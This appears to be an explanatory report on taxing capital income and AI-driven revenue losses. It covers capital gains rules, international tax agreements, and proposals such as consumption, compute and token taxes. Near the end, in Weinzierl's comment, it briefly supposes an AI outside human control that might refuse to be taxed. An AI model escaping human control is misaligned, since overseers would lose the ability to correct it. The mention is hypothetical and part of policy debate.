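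Ending the exemption at death, known in the United States as stepped-up basis, is probably the simplest large improvement. Canada already treats most assets as sold when the owner dies. In 2021 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that raising the top US tax rate on capital gains to 39.6% would reduce revenue by $33 billion over ten years if the exemption stayed, because people would sell fewer assets. If the exemption ended, the same increase would raise $113 billion.

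### Profits left in companies and wages paid as profits

Owners who control a company have further ways to delay or reduce tax. If the tax on dividends rises, they can leave the profit in the company, as the French owner-managers did. That may be harmless while the company invests the money in its business, but it is a problem for the tax office if the company buys shares and holiday homes or lends the money to its owner.

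Governments have rules against both. The United States charges an extra 20% on undistributed income in certain closely held companies that mainly hold investments. Since 2024 the Netherlands has taxed most loans above €500,000 from a company to its main owner as if they were dividends.

Owners can also relabel pay as profit. Suppose a consultant's company earns $200,000 from her work. If her country taxes wages at 45% and distributed profit at 30% in total, paying herself entirely in dividends saves her $30,000. AI could worsen this problem, because a consultant who uses AI agents instead of junior staff can plausibly argue that more of the income comes from software. Officials have no reliable way to separate that income from what she earns through her own work. Governments can require owners to pay themselves a reasonable salary, but Hebous and colleagues note that the rules become complex.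 Brollo and colleagues conclude that tax rates on labor and capital should be similar, so that owners gain little from relabeling their pay.

Norway came close to this with a 2006 reform. A company pays 22% on its profit, and the shareholder then pays about 38% on the dividend, so the government takes 51.5% of distributed profit. But shareholders receive a tax-free allowance, roughly equal to what their money would have earned in safe government bonds. The extra tax therefore falls mainly on returns above the safe rate, which include both rewards for risk and economic rent. That makes it a better fit than a plain tax on all dividends for the April note's goal of capturing rent without discouraging investment. Owners can still defer the tax, however. They took out large dividends before the reform, and afterward many kept their profits in holding companies.

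### Owners who leave and accounts abroad

Capital owners are less mobile than their capital, as Hebous and colleagues argue, but the richest can still move and save a lot of tax by doing so. An entrepreneur with $100 million of unrealized gains who moves from a country that taxes such gains at 25% to Switzerland, which generally doesn't tax private investors' gains on shares, could save $25 million.

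An exit tax reduces that incentive by treating shares as sold on the day the owner leaves. The owner then owes tax without having received any money from a sale. Norway tightened its exit tax in 2024, after several of its richest residents had moved to Switzerland, and gave people who leave up to 12 years to pay. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live and applies an exit tax to wealthy people who give up citizenship.

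Research on Scandinavian wealth taxes by Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues suggests that migration limits revenue only modestly. They estimated that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point eventually reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%. For an investor who earns 5% a year, that increase costs as much as a 20-point rise in the tax rate on capital income. But the response might be larger in a small country whose neighbors speak the same language and have lower taxes, and a few departures reduce revenue more when a handful of founders own most of the valuable shares.

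People can also stay at home and hide their money abroad. Until the 2010s, a tax office usually learned about a foreign bank account only if it already suspected someone and asked. Now more than 100 jurisdictions exchange bank data automatically. For example, if a Brazilian resident has an account in Luxembourg, the bank reports the balance and investment income to Luxembourg's tax office, which sends the data to Brazil's. In 2023 governments exchanged information on about 134 million accounts holding almost €12 trillion.

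The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimated that about a quarter of household wealth held offshore now escapes tax, whereas owners once hid most of it. The system doesn't cover most real estate, and the United States collects data on Americans' foreign accounts under its own law but sends less information in return.

Many poorer countries are further behind in taxing capital income. According to *How to tax the ultra rich*, from the International Centre for Tax and Development, capital gains taxes raise much less than they should across much of sub-Saharan Africa. Tax offices there often lack the data to enforce them, and officials face political obstacles when they investigate the elite. To follow the IMF staff's advice, these countries would need to spend years improving their records and tax office staffing before higher rates would raise much revenue.

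### Should governments tax capital income at all?

For decades, the standard theoretical answer was no, at least in the long run. A tax on capital income makes future spending more expensive than present spending, and the effect compounds. With a return of 7% and a yearly tax of 25%, a saved dollar buys 1.6% less after one year than it would have bought without the tax. After 30 years it buys 39% less, and after a century 81% less:

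Loss after n years = 1 − (1.0525 ÷ 1.07)ⁿ

In the 1980s, Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd showed that the best long-run tax on capital in their models is zero. In Judd's version, one group owns all the capital and another lives on wages. Even a government that cares only about the workers should eventually stop taxing capital, because the tax leaves the economy with less capital and therefore lower wages.

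Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz had reached a similar conclusion in 1976 with a different argument. If two people earn the same salary, and one saves while the other spends everything, a tax on interest takes more from the saver, although both had the same opportunities. The government can redistribute from high earners to low earners by taxing wages, so taxing savings as well adds a second distortion and brings no benefit.

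In a 2020 paper, Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning reexamined the models of Chamley and Judd and found that the best long-run tax is zero only under particular conditions. Much depends on how owners react when they expect a lower return. They might save less, because saving earns less, or save more, because they need a larger fortune to support the same future spending. In Judd's model, if the tendency to save more is stronger, announcing higher future taxes makes owners save more now, and the best long-run tax is positive. If the tendency to save less is stronger, the best tax falls to zero, but that may take centuries.

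Theorists still disagree. V. V. Chari, Juan Pablo Nicolini and Pedro Teles replied in the same year that a government with a wide enough choice of taxes, and a limit on how much existing wealth it can seize, should still leave capital untaxed in the long run. Nakatani and Miyamoto, in their paper on taxes and automation, also conclude that the tax on capital should be zero.

Hebous and colleagues base their case mainly on facts that the older models leave out. Much wealth comes from inheritance or economic rent rather than saved wages. Richer people tend to earn higher returns, partly because they get better advice, and many will never spend most of what they own. This undermines the comparison between the saver and the spender, because people with large capital incomes often started with better opportunities. They add that if AI reduced labor's share of income, a government that taxed only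 work would have to keep raising the rate.

They accept that the objection partly holds for ordinary savers. They suggest letting people save for retirement in tax-free accounts with yearly contribution limits, and taxing capital income outside those accounts. A nurse could then save for old age without the 39% loss, while a billionaire could shelter only a tiny part of a fortune.

### Shareholders the tax does not reach

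Those accounts now hold so much stock that a personal tax misses most of the profits of American companies. Theo Burke and Steven Rosenthal of the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, estimated that in 2019 foreigners owned about 40% of American corporate stock, retirement accounts about 30% and charities about 5%. Only about a quarter was in accounts whose owners pay US tax on dividends and gains as they receive them, down from more than four fifths in 1965. Estimates vary with the method, and Acemoglu and colleagues use a higher figure.

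If American companies pay $100 in dividends and $25 of that goes to taxable accounts, a 25% personal tax raises $6.25. Foreign shareholders may also owe American withholding tax. Retirement savers usually pay income tax when they withdraw money, but that tax mostly recovers the deduction they received for contributing, so their investment return is nearly untaxed.

Personal taxes on capital income would cover only some owners of AI companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept a stake of about 26%, and foundations don't pay personal income tax. The founders, employees and early investors of AI companies do owe the tax if they live in a country that charges it, and their gains are probably among the largest that any government could tax this way.

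The tax could still cover foreigners if every country taxed its own residents, since an American company's Norwegian shareholders pay tax in Norway. But the revenue would go to the countries where shareholders live, which may not be the countries where workers lose their jobs.

### How taxpayers responded to past reforms

Investors react strongly to the date of a tax increase. In 1986 Americans knew that the top rate on long-term capital gains would rise from 20% to 28% the following year. They realized $328 billion of gains in 1986, up from $172 billion in 1985, and then $148 billion in 1987. Neither the 1986 surge nor the 1987 drop was a good guide to the reform's long-run effect.

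Ole Agersnap and Owen Zidar estimated the longer-run response by comparing American states that changed their tax rates. They found that revenue would be highest at a capital gains rate between 38% and 47%, well above the current federal rate of 23.8%. By contrast, the Penn Wharton estimate is that a rate of 39.6% would lose revenue unless Congress also ended stepped-up basis, which exempts gains on assets held until death. The two estimates differ on how long people are willing to wait before they sell, so ending that exemption matters most if the Penn Wharton estimate is right.

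France cut its tax on most capital income in 2018 by replacing progressive rates with a flat rate of 30%. The dividends that households reported rose from about €14 billion to €23 billion in a year. A government evaluation committee found no clear sign that companies invested more, so the cut seems mainly to have led owners to take out profits they had kept in their companies.

More recent reforms have gone in different directions:

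| Country | Change | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Since January 2026, a 10% tax on dividends above 50,000 reais a month from one company, after three decades of exemption | Companies could declare dividends from earlier profits by the end of 2025 and avoid the tax |
| Belgium | A 10% tax on gains that private investors make on shares from 2026 | Gains from before 2026 stay exempt |
| Netherlands | A bill, which the lower house passed in February 2026, to tax yearly gains on listed shares at 36% from 2028 | Investors can subtract losses only from later gains |
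| Canada | A plan in 2024 to tax two thirds of large capital gains instead of half | The government dropped it in March 2025 |

It is too early to measure how much the first two raise. The Canadian plan provides no evidence because it failed politically, after business owners and doctors with their own companies objected. The Dutch bill comes closest to the yearly taxation in the worked example, but it would tax real estate and start-up shares only when they are sold, because of the problems with valuation and cash.

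### Does the IMF give its members this advice?

The IMF rarely recommends taxing wealth or capital gains in its regular reviews of member countries, according to the charity Oxfam's *Time to Walk the Talk* (2026). Oxfam America's *Wealth largely absent from IMF tax guidance, benefiting the rich* counts 30 such recommendations out of 1,049 on tax, or about 3%.

The count comes from *Progressive Rhetoric, Regressive Reality* by Kentikelenis and Stubbs (2025), who had funding from Oxfam and published their data. They read 187 reports on 125 countries from reviews between January 2022 and April 2024. They found 19 recommendations on capital gains and 11 on wealth, a category that includes inheritance tax, so the total of 30 is correct. High-income countries received 21 of them. For example, the IMF advised New Zealand, Hong Kong and the Bahamas to introduce a capital gains tax, and the United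 States, Britain and Australia to close loopholes in theirs.

But the 30 recommendations leave out some advice on personal capital income. Kentikelenis and Stubbs counted gains on real estate under property tax and had no separate category for dividends. The 30 don't include the IMF's 2023 advice that Brazil tax dividends again, which Brazil has since done. Kentikelenis and Stubbs also excluded countries with an IMF program, because governments negotiate the terms of those programs. Adding all 101 recommendations on property would bring the share to 12%, but most of them probably have little to do with capital gains. Another 242 recommendations concerned tax administration, and some of those could help enforce taxes on capital income. The true share is therefore higher than 3%, but it is unlikely to be large.

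But the IMF recommended that Sweden lower taxes on deferred capital gains to reduce distortions in its housing market, according to Eastern Eye's *What IMF tax advice means for inequality, and where India fits in*. The cut would address lock-in, where homeowners have a reason not to move because they would face a large tax bill on selling.

The IMF does not appear to have answered the count directly. Vitor Gaspar, then head of its Fiscal Affairs Department, had said in April 2024 that taxing the returns from wealth is generally fairer and less distorting than taxing wealth itself. This explains why the IMF seldom recommends wealth taxes, but makes its small number of recommendations on capital gains harder to explain. According to Regfollower, a tax news site, the IMF recommends VAT so often to poorer countries because much of their economy is informal and their tax offices are too weak to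 collect more from direct taxes. Oxfam replies that the IMF could do more to strengthen those offices.

The count is also limited because it ends in April 2024, a month after Hebous and colleagues published their guide and two months before the staff paper on generative AI came out. Nobody has yet published a similar count for later reviews, so it is unclear whether IMF missions now give finance ministries the advice in the staff's papers.

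## Why can corporate tax not make up the loss in countries that buy AI?

When a firm replaces employees with an AI service from abroad, its government loses the tax on their pay and can usually tax only what the firm saves. Barhoumi and colleagues therefore write that higher corporate taxes "may only partially offset" the lost revenue, and that the problem is worst in AI-using countries. A calculation for a single firm supports their view. But better international tax rules would recover little of this revenue, and whether the displaced workers find other jobs matters more.

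### Where the money goes

Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on staff, and the government collects 35% of that in income tax and social security contributions. The firm replaces them with a foreign AI service that costs $600,000 a year. The government loses $350,000. The firm's profit rises by $400,000, which brings in $100,000 at a corporate tax rate of 25%, so the government collects $250,000 less overall.

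If the government taxed only the extra profit, it would need a rate of 87.5% to close the gap. The firm would keep only $50,000 of its savings and might not automate. The government could instead raise the rate on all profits. If the firm made $1 million in profit before it automated, a rate of about 43% would be enough, but firms that had kept their staff would have to pay it too.

The shortfall depends on what the AI service costs:

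| Yearly fee | Extra profit | Corporate tax at 25% | Shortfall | Tax rate on the extra profit that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $900,000 | $225,000 | $125,000 | 39% |
| $300,000 | $700,000 | $175,000 | $175,000 | 50% |
| $600,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | 87.5% |
| $800,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 | impossible |

Once the fee exceeds $650,000, the extra profit is smaller than the lost tax, so even a 100% rate would not close the gap. This is probably why the staff mention market concentration. If a few AI companies dominate the market, they can charge almost as much as the wages they replace, and most of the savings go abroad. Cheaper AI is better for the buying country's budget, as long as the firm using it keeps the savings as profit.

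The government could tax more of the fee if the AI company were domestic. Suppose the company spends $200,000 of the $600,000 fee on its own staff and $250,000 on imported chips and other foreign supplies, and keeps $150,000 as profit. The government collects $70,000 on the wages and $37,500 on the profit, which reduces the shortfall from $250,000 to $142,500. Some loss remains because profit is taxed at a lower rate than wages and part of the fee still goes abroad.

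New jobs for the displaced workers make a larger difference. If they all find work at their old pay, the government recovers the full $350,000 and ends up $100,000 ahead, even though the AI provider is foreign. It breaks even if their combined pay is about 71% of what it was, not counting any unemployment benefits it pays in the meantime.

### Why the foreign provider owes no local tax

The firm deducts the AI fee, just as it used to deduct wages. A government that refused the deduction would collect another $150,000 in the example. But tax treaties generally require it to treat payments to foreign and domestic suppliers alike, so it would have to refuse the deduction for domestic AI services too.

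An AI provider normally owes corporate tax only in countries where it has a permanent establishment, such as an office or another fixed place of business. This rule comes from the League of Nations, which published the first model tax treaties in 1928 (Bajpai, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, 2026). A company with many customers in a country usually needed premises or agents there then, but an AI company can now serve a million customers from a data center on another continent. The G24, a group of developing countries, argues in its *Submission on Workstream II* (2026) that digitalization has fundamentally changed the traditional basis for taxing services.

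VAT doesn't fill the gap either. At a rate of 20%, the firm owes $120,000 in VAT on the imported service but normally gets it all back. But in many countries, banks, insurers and hospitals can't recover the VAT they pay because they don't charge it on most of their own services. If the firm in the example were a bank, the government would keep the $120,000. The bank's extra profit would fall to $280,000, and the total shortfall would be $160,000 instead of $250,000.

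### Profit shifting and tax competition

Many large AI companies have local offices, but those offices may earn little profit. Suppose the provider's subsidiary in the buying country sells the service for $600,000 and pays its foreign parent $570,000 for the right to sell it. After $18,000 in local costs, the subsidiary has a profit of $12,000 and owes $3,000 in tax.

The firm that buys the AI can also shift profit if it belongs to a multinational group. A group company in a country with a 5% tax rate could buy the service for $600,000 and resell it to the firm for $900,000. The firm's extra profit would fall from $400,000 to $100,000, and the tax on it from $100,000 to $25,000. Tax rules require related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge. Compliance is hard to check when the group has adapted the AI system to its own business and nobody sells a comparable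 one.

A higher corporate tax rate makes such arrangements more profitable. Moving a dollar of profit from a country with a 25% rate to one with a 5% rate saves 20 cents. If the first country raises its rate to 43%, the saving rises to 38 cents. The government would also risk losing real investment, since companies can compare tax rates when choosing where to put an office or factory.

Bajpai cites an estimate that profit shifting by multinationals costs $311 billion a year worldwide. Lower-income countries lose $47 billion a year to tax abuse of all kinds, including wealth that individuals hide offshore. Rich countries lose much more, but their losses equal 9% of their public health budgets, compared with 49% in lower-income countries.

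### What changes in international rules could bring in

The April note calls international cooperation on taxation pivotal, especially for emerging and developing economies, but doesn't endorse a particular agreement. Governments have negotiated for years over how to tax digital companies, mostly without AI in mind. Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI's benefits* points out that the OECD's two-part plan for taxing multinationals does not explicitly address AI.

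If the provider in the example earns a 30% profit margin, $180,000 of its $600,000 fee is profit. The buying country would collect $45,000, or 18% of its $250,000 shortfall, if it could tax all of that profit at 25%. The table shows what each of the main proposals would collect.

| Measure | Would it reach AI fees? | Revenue from the $600,000 fee | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reallocation of profits | Only fees paid to very large, profitable groups | $7,500 | Stalled |
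| Global minimum tax | No | None | In force in many countries, with US groups largely exempt |
| Digital services tax of 3% | Usually not | $18,000 if a country extended it to AI fees | In force in more than a dozen countries, under threat of US tariffs |
| Withholding tax of 10% | Yes, unless a treaty forbids it | $60,000 | Already possible for many poorer countries |
| UN protocol on services | Probably | $13,500 under an existing UN formula | Draft without tax rates |

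### The OECD's plan to reallocate profits

In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a plan to let market countries, where a company's customers are, tax part of its profit even if it has no office there. The OECD's *Cross-border and international tax* describes this part of the plan, Amount A, as a reallocation system for the biggest and most profitable multinationals. It would apply to groups with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%. Market countries would share the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin.

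In the example, $120,000 of the provider's profit is above the 10% margin. The buying country would tax a quarter of that, $30,000, and collect $7,500. An AI developer with large sales but no profit would owe nothing.

The OECD estimated in 2023 that Amount A would raise between $17 billion and $32 billion a year worldwide from large companies of all kinds. The United States would probably lose revenue. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated the loss at $1.4 billion in a single year and expected American groups to generate about 70% of the reallocated profit, according to Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement*. The treaty can take effect only if countries that are home to at least 60% of the affected groups ratify it, which is practically impossible without the United States.

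The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026) reported in January that Amount A had made no progress in 2025 and that the deadlines for signing and ratifying it had passed. In June, the firm still considered it on hold and thought it might never succeed.

Governments have since resumed talks, but with modest aims. In May, the finance ministers and central bankers of the G7, a group of seven rich countries, asked for a progress report by the end of 2026, by which time they hoped to have a shared understanding of the problem (Bloomberg Tax, *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End*, 2026). At the end of October, the OECD said participating countries had asked it for a plan to continue the work (Law360, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*). Rebecca Burch, a US Treasury official, wants countries to examine whether existing rules are inadequate before discussing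 new ones, and disputes that broader taxing rights are the answer, according to EY (2026).

### The global minimum tax

The other part of the OECD plan is a 15% minimum tax for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15% on its profit in some country, that country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can. If neither does, other countries can claim shares based on the group's employees and physical assets there, so a country that has only the group's customers gets nothing.

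American groups are now largely exempt from the global minimum tax. After Congress drafted retaliatory measures against countries that used the last-resort rule, the G7 agreed in June 2025 to exclude US groups, according to City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*. In January 2026 the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the OECD's tax forum adopted a "side by side" arrangement based on that deal. The arrangement exempts groups whose home country has an eligible tax system. Liechtenstein's government has already proposed changing its law to match.

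The OECD's announcement, *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*, stresses that countries keep the first right to tax income generated within their borders. A government can therefore still collect the minimum tax on profit that an American group reports locally, but that doesn't help if the AI company reports no profit there.

The minimum tax makes it less attractive for AI buyers to shift their own savings abroad. In the resale example, a large European group would owe at least 15% on the $300,000 it moved, instead of 5%. But the extra $30,000 would go to the low-tax country or the group's home country. The country where the workers lost their jobs would benefit only if the group decided not to shift the profit.

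Before the American exemption, the OECD estimated that the minimum tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year worldwide. Countries that buy AI would collect almost none of that from the fees their firms pay for it.

### Digital services taxes and American tariffs

Some governments have stopped waiting for an agreement and tax digital companies' local revenue, whether or not the companies make a profit. More than a dozen countries have these digital services taxes, which typically apply only to the largest technology companies, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). Most cover advertising, online marketplaces or the sale of user data, so they would usually not apply to a firm's subscription to an AI model.

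A country could use a broader tax, as India did from 2020 to 2024, when it charged foreign companies 2% on a wide range of online sales, including services. India has since abolished the charge. In the example, a 3% tax on AI fees would raise $18,000. Making up the whole $250,000 shortfall would take a rate of about 42%, even if the provider didn't raise its price.

Existing digital services taxes raise useful but small amounts. Britain's 2% tax raised roughly £800 million in the 2024–25 fiscal year, about 0.1% of the country's tax revenue.

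American retaliation against a digital services tax could cost a country far more than the tax raises. On June 26, 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax on US companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. A country that sells $10 billion of goods a year to the United States would be risking that trade for a tax that might raise $100 million.

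It is unclear whether Trump could carry out the threat. In February, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, and the law he turned to next allows tariffs for only 150 days. But a country can give in to a threat before a court rules on it. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, to restart trade talks with Washington.

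### Withholding taxes on services

A withholding tax requires the customer to subtract tax from the fee and send it to the government. At 10%, the firm in the example would pay the AI company $540,000 and the government $60,000. The $60,000 is the largest sum in the table. The tax is relatively easy to collect from businesses because they are within the government's reach, but it works less well for AI subscriptions that individuals buy with a credit card.

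The local firm often bears the tax because its contract guarantees the AI company the full fee. To leave the AI company with $600,000, the firm would have to pay about $667,000 before tax. The government would collect $67,000 in withholding tax but $17,000 less in corporate tax. The net gain of $50,000 would come entirely from the local firm's after-tax profit.

American companies also object that such a tax ignores their costs. A provider with a 5% margin earns $30,000 on a $600,000 contract but would owe $60,000 under a 10% withholding tax. The National Foreign Trade Council, an American business association, makes this argument in its *NFTC Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft Protocol on the Taxation of Income* (2026). The council also cites an Oxford Economics study that found developing countries would lose more revenue from weaker trade, investment and growth than they gained from a similar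 tax. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, commissioned the study, and the result depends on the tax rate, which negotiators have not yet proposed.

The main legal obstacle in richer countries is tax treaties, many of which forbid taxing services from a company without a local presence. About 81% of the world's services imports by value are between countries with a tax treaty, but only 11% of low-income countries' services imports are, according to ICTD's *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*. Many of the poorest countries could therefore tax AI fees now. Brazil, which is richer but also has no income tax treaty with the United States, already withholds tax on many payments for foreign services.

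### The UN tax convention

Developing countries, led by the African Group at the United Nations, have pushed for new tax rules that the OECD doesn't control. UN negotiators are working on a framework convention and two protocols, and are due to submit all three to the General Assembly in the second half of 2027. One protocol covers income from cross-border services "in an increasingly digitalized and globalized economy", according to the United Nations' *Workstream II Co-Leads' Draft Issues Note* (2025).

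The negotiators published a draft of the services protocol in July 2026. It would let a country tax payments for remote services, including automated digital services, if the payer or the users are in that country. An AI service would probably count as an automated digital service, and if not, the draft has a general category for "any payment in consideration for any service". The provider could choose between a withholding tax on the fee and ordinary tax on part of its profit.

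Nobody can calculate the revenue yet because the draft leaves every maximum rate blank and doesn't set a formula for the profit. The UN's existing model treaty has a formula for digital services, which multiplies local revenue by the company's profit margin and lets the customer's country tax 30% of the result. In the example, the country could tax $54,000 of profit, and a 25% tax would raise $13,500.

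ICTD warns that companies could exploit gaps in the draft. An AI company might place a few employees in a country and be taxed there only on the profit those employees earn. A group could also leave very little profit in the subsidiary that sells the service, because the draft doesn't take the whole group's profit into account.

More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions object to the draft for a different reason, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026). They worry that both protocols rely too heavily on existing treaties and on the rules for prices between related companies, and they want a clause to keep the protocols from blocking more fundamental reform.

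The largest problem for taxing AI is that the United States has left the talks and says it will reject their outcome. If it doesn't join, the protocol can't change US treaties with other countries. A country with a US tax treaty would still be unable to tax most AI fees its firms pay directly to an American company. It might be able to tax fees paid to the company's Irish subsidiary, but only if Ireland accepted the protocol.

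That is uncertain too. The sixth round of talks began in Nairobi on November 30, two weeks after negotiators released a revised draft of the convention. According to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a running log by a campaign group, Ireland spoke there for all 27 EU members and asked for optional protocols and for existing agreements to change only between countries that explicitly consent. The draft had not yet settled how the services protocol would affect existing treaties.

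### Could growth make up the loss?

All of these remedies would leave most of the $250,000 shortfall uncovered. A country could still recover the money in tax from its other firms and workers if AI raised their incomes enough. The table below applies the same tax rates and AI price to a country with a national income of $100 billion, of which $60 billion is wages and $40 billion is profit. The country collects $31 billion in tax before its firms buy AI.

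| Wages that AI replaces | Fees paid abroad | Revenue if displaced workers stay jobless | Rise in national income that restores revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $3 billion | $29.75 billion | 1.1% |
| $10 billion | $6 billion | $28.5 billion | 2.2% |
| $15 billion | $9 billion | $27.25 billion | 3.5% |

The last column compares national income with its level before AI, including anything displaced workers earn in new jobs. It assumes that wages and profits grow in proportion.

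These increases are not large, and AI may not benefit AI-using countries equally. Barhoumi and colleagues rely on *The Global Impact of AI*, a 2025 IMF working paper by Cerutti and colleagues. Its model of the world economy accounts for how much of each country's work AI can affect, how prepared the country is to adopt AI, and how well it can get the necessary data and technology. AI could add more than twice as much growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

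Suppose AI raises income over a decade by 5% in an advanced economy and 2% in a low-income one, roughly in line with that ratio. The advanced economy would come out ahead in every row of the table, even if it imported all of its AI, but the low-income one would come out ahead only in the first row. The staff caution that the paper doesn't explicitly model the institutional and organizational obstacles that slow adoption, so its estimates may be too high where those obstacles are large. The estimates are also for output rather than tax revenue, and some of that output may become untaxed profit for foreign owners.

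However, low-income countries have fewer of the office jobs that AI can do, and they tax wages less. If the government in the first example collected only 10% of wages, it would lose $100,000 when the firm automated and gain the same amount in corporate tax. The direct loss is largest in rich countries that tax wages heavily and import their AI, as much of Europe does.

The problem is worse for countries that export services. If an American bank replaces a foreign call center with AI, the bank keeps the savings and the United States taxes them. The call center's home country loses the tax on the workers' pay and the owner's profit, and has no local firm with higher profits to tax instead. The April note warns that AI could bring services and manufacturing back to advanced economies. A higher corporate tax in the call center's country would recover nothing from the bank.

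## Which other taxes on AI are proposed, and who backs them?

Higher corporate taxes and robot taxes are two of many ideas for replacing lost revenue. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American governments without recommending any one of them. Korinek and Lockwood would start with taxes on consumption. Several left-wing members of Congress prefer a charge on AI output or a public stake in AI companies. As of December 2026, no country appears to have a national tax on computing power, AI output or robots in general.

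The table shows who would pay under each main proposal and how much money is involved. The rates are examples, and the figures per $100 billion don't account for how companies would respond.

| Proposal | Who pays | What it might raise |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Sellers, who pass it on to customers | Roughly $3 trillion over ten years from a 5% American VAT |
| Compute tax | Data center owners or chip importers | At 10%, $10 billion for every $100 billion spent on AI chips |
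| Token tax | AI companies or their customers | At 3%, $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI sales |
| Excess profit tax | Unusually profitable companies | At 30%, $30 billion for every $100 billion of profit above a set return |
| Electricity levy | Data center operators | Up to $18 billion a year worldwide |
| Public stake | Existing shareholders of AI companies | A share of future dividends and of any rise in value |

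### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood's January 2026 Brookings article on tax policy summarizes their longer technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). In the paper, they ask how governments should tax an economy in which machines can do almost all valuable work. They divide the change into two stages. In the first, people lose their role as workers but still own the machines and consume what the machines produce. In the second, AI systems also absorb a growing share of resources, for example by building data centers and power plants, and little of the output reaches people.

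Taxes on labor fail in the first stage because they can't raise more than workers earn. If pay fell to 5% of national income, a 50% tax on it would raise only 2.5% of national income. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely mainly on consumption taxes, which don't depend on wages.

Consumption taxes also have an advantage over taxes on capital income because they don't reduce the return on saving. Suppose someone can spend $100 now or invest it for a year at 7%. With a 25% consumption tax, the $100 buys $80 worth of goods now, or the $107 buys $85.60 worth next year. Waiting still buys 7% more. A 25% tax on capital income would cut the gain to 5.25%.

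A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time levy on the wealth people already own:

Equivalent rate = consumption tax rate ÷ (1 + consumption tax rate)

At 25%, the equivalent rate is 20%. The levy on existing wealth lets the tax reach owners of capital without discouraging new investment. It also falls on retired people who have already paid income tax on the money they saved.

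The usual objection to consumption taxes is that they are regressive, because poor people spend a larger share of their income. Korinek and Lockwood answer that the effect depends on how the government uses the money. Suppose one household spends $30,000 a year and another spends $200,000. A 20% tax collects $46,000 from the two. If the government splits that equally between them, the first household gains $17,000 overall and the second loses $17,000. Governments could also tax each person's income minus net savings, with higher rates for people who spend more.

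*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reaches a similar result. In its model, a higher consumption tax reduces inequality if the revenue pays for a universal basic income, but increases inequality if the government spends it on capital investment or subsidies for AI.

Consumption taxes also have limits, because high rates lead more people to buy on the black market, or to cook and repair things at home instead of paying someone. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing purchases that are easy to monitor, such as digital services, more heavily than goods that people can easily trade illegally. If these limits keep consumption taxes too low, they accept a supplementary tax on ordinary returns to capital.

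### AI for consumers and AI for businesses

By the same principle, Korinek and Lockwood treat an AI service differently depending on who buys it. A person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot is consuming it, so the government can tax the subscription like any other purchase. A publisher that pays for AI translation is using it to make a book. If the government taxes both the translation and the book, the reader pays tax twice, and the publisher has a reason to use less AI than is efficient.

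The tax on the book covers the AI's contribution even if the publisher is exempt. VAT already works this way. It also suits AI-using countries better than corporate tax does, because they can tax what their residents buy even if the AI provider has no office there. But it raises little if the firm that saves money with AI exports its products, because most countries don't charge VAT on exports.

Korinek and Lockwood therefore favor taxes on digital services, AI output and robot services sold to consumers, and would leave taxes on robots and computing power mainly for the second stage. San Francisco has taxed one such consumer service, rides in driverless cars, at up to 3.25% since 2020. The city taxes rides with a human driver at the same rate, so the tax doesn't discourage automation.

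### Taxing AI's own wealth

In the second stage, neither wages nor consumption would be a large enough tax base. Owners of AI companies might reinvest nearly all their profits because they already have everything they want to buy, or AI systems might make the investment decisions themselves. The only way for other people to benefit would then be to tax the capital directly.

The paper compares this to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose AI systems own $100 of capital, which grows to $120 in a year. A 4% tax takes $4.80 and leaves $115.20 to grow, while a 10% tax takes $12 and leaves $108. The higher tax raises more at first, but from the sixteenth year on, the lower tax raises more each year because the capital it taxes has grown faster.

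In the simplest version of the model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. A society that cares more about future generations should therefore set a lower rate. The rate applies to the whole stock of capital, not just the profit, so the $4.80 is 24% of the year's $20 gain. If people are less willing to put off consumption in return for later growth, the best rate in the same example is about 11%.

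Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, doubts that the second stage would change taxation much. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he points out that most governments already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, and argues that these taxes make people more willing to accept the economic system. He sees nothing new in taxing AI's owners if humans still control AI, and asks why an AI outside human control would let anyone tax it.

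Weinzierl considers the first stage more urgent, because many people would have to live without a job. He would rather use consumption tax revenue to subsidize work, including meaningful work that is unpaid today, than pay a universal basic income.

### How the paper relates to the IMF and Anthropic

Korinek and Lockwood agree with the IMF staff that governments should avoid a general robot tax for now and tax economic rents more heavily. They disagree with the staff about taxing ordinary returns to capital. The staff want to strengthen taxes on individuals' capital income, but Korinek and Lockwood would use such taxes only as a fallback.

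The two groups know each other's work. Korinek helped organize the IMF's December 2025 workshop and moderated its session on technological advances (IMF, 2025). Era Dabla-Norris and Anh Nguyen, who worked on the IMF's April note, commented on the Brookings paper. The groups' agreement on robot taxes is therefore not fully independent, although both draw on the much older production efficiency theorem.

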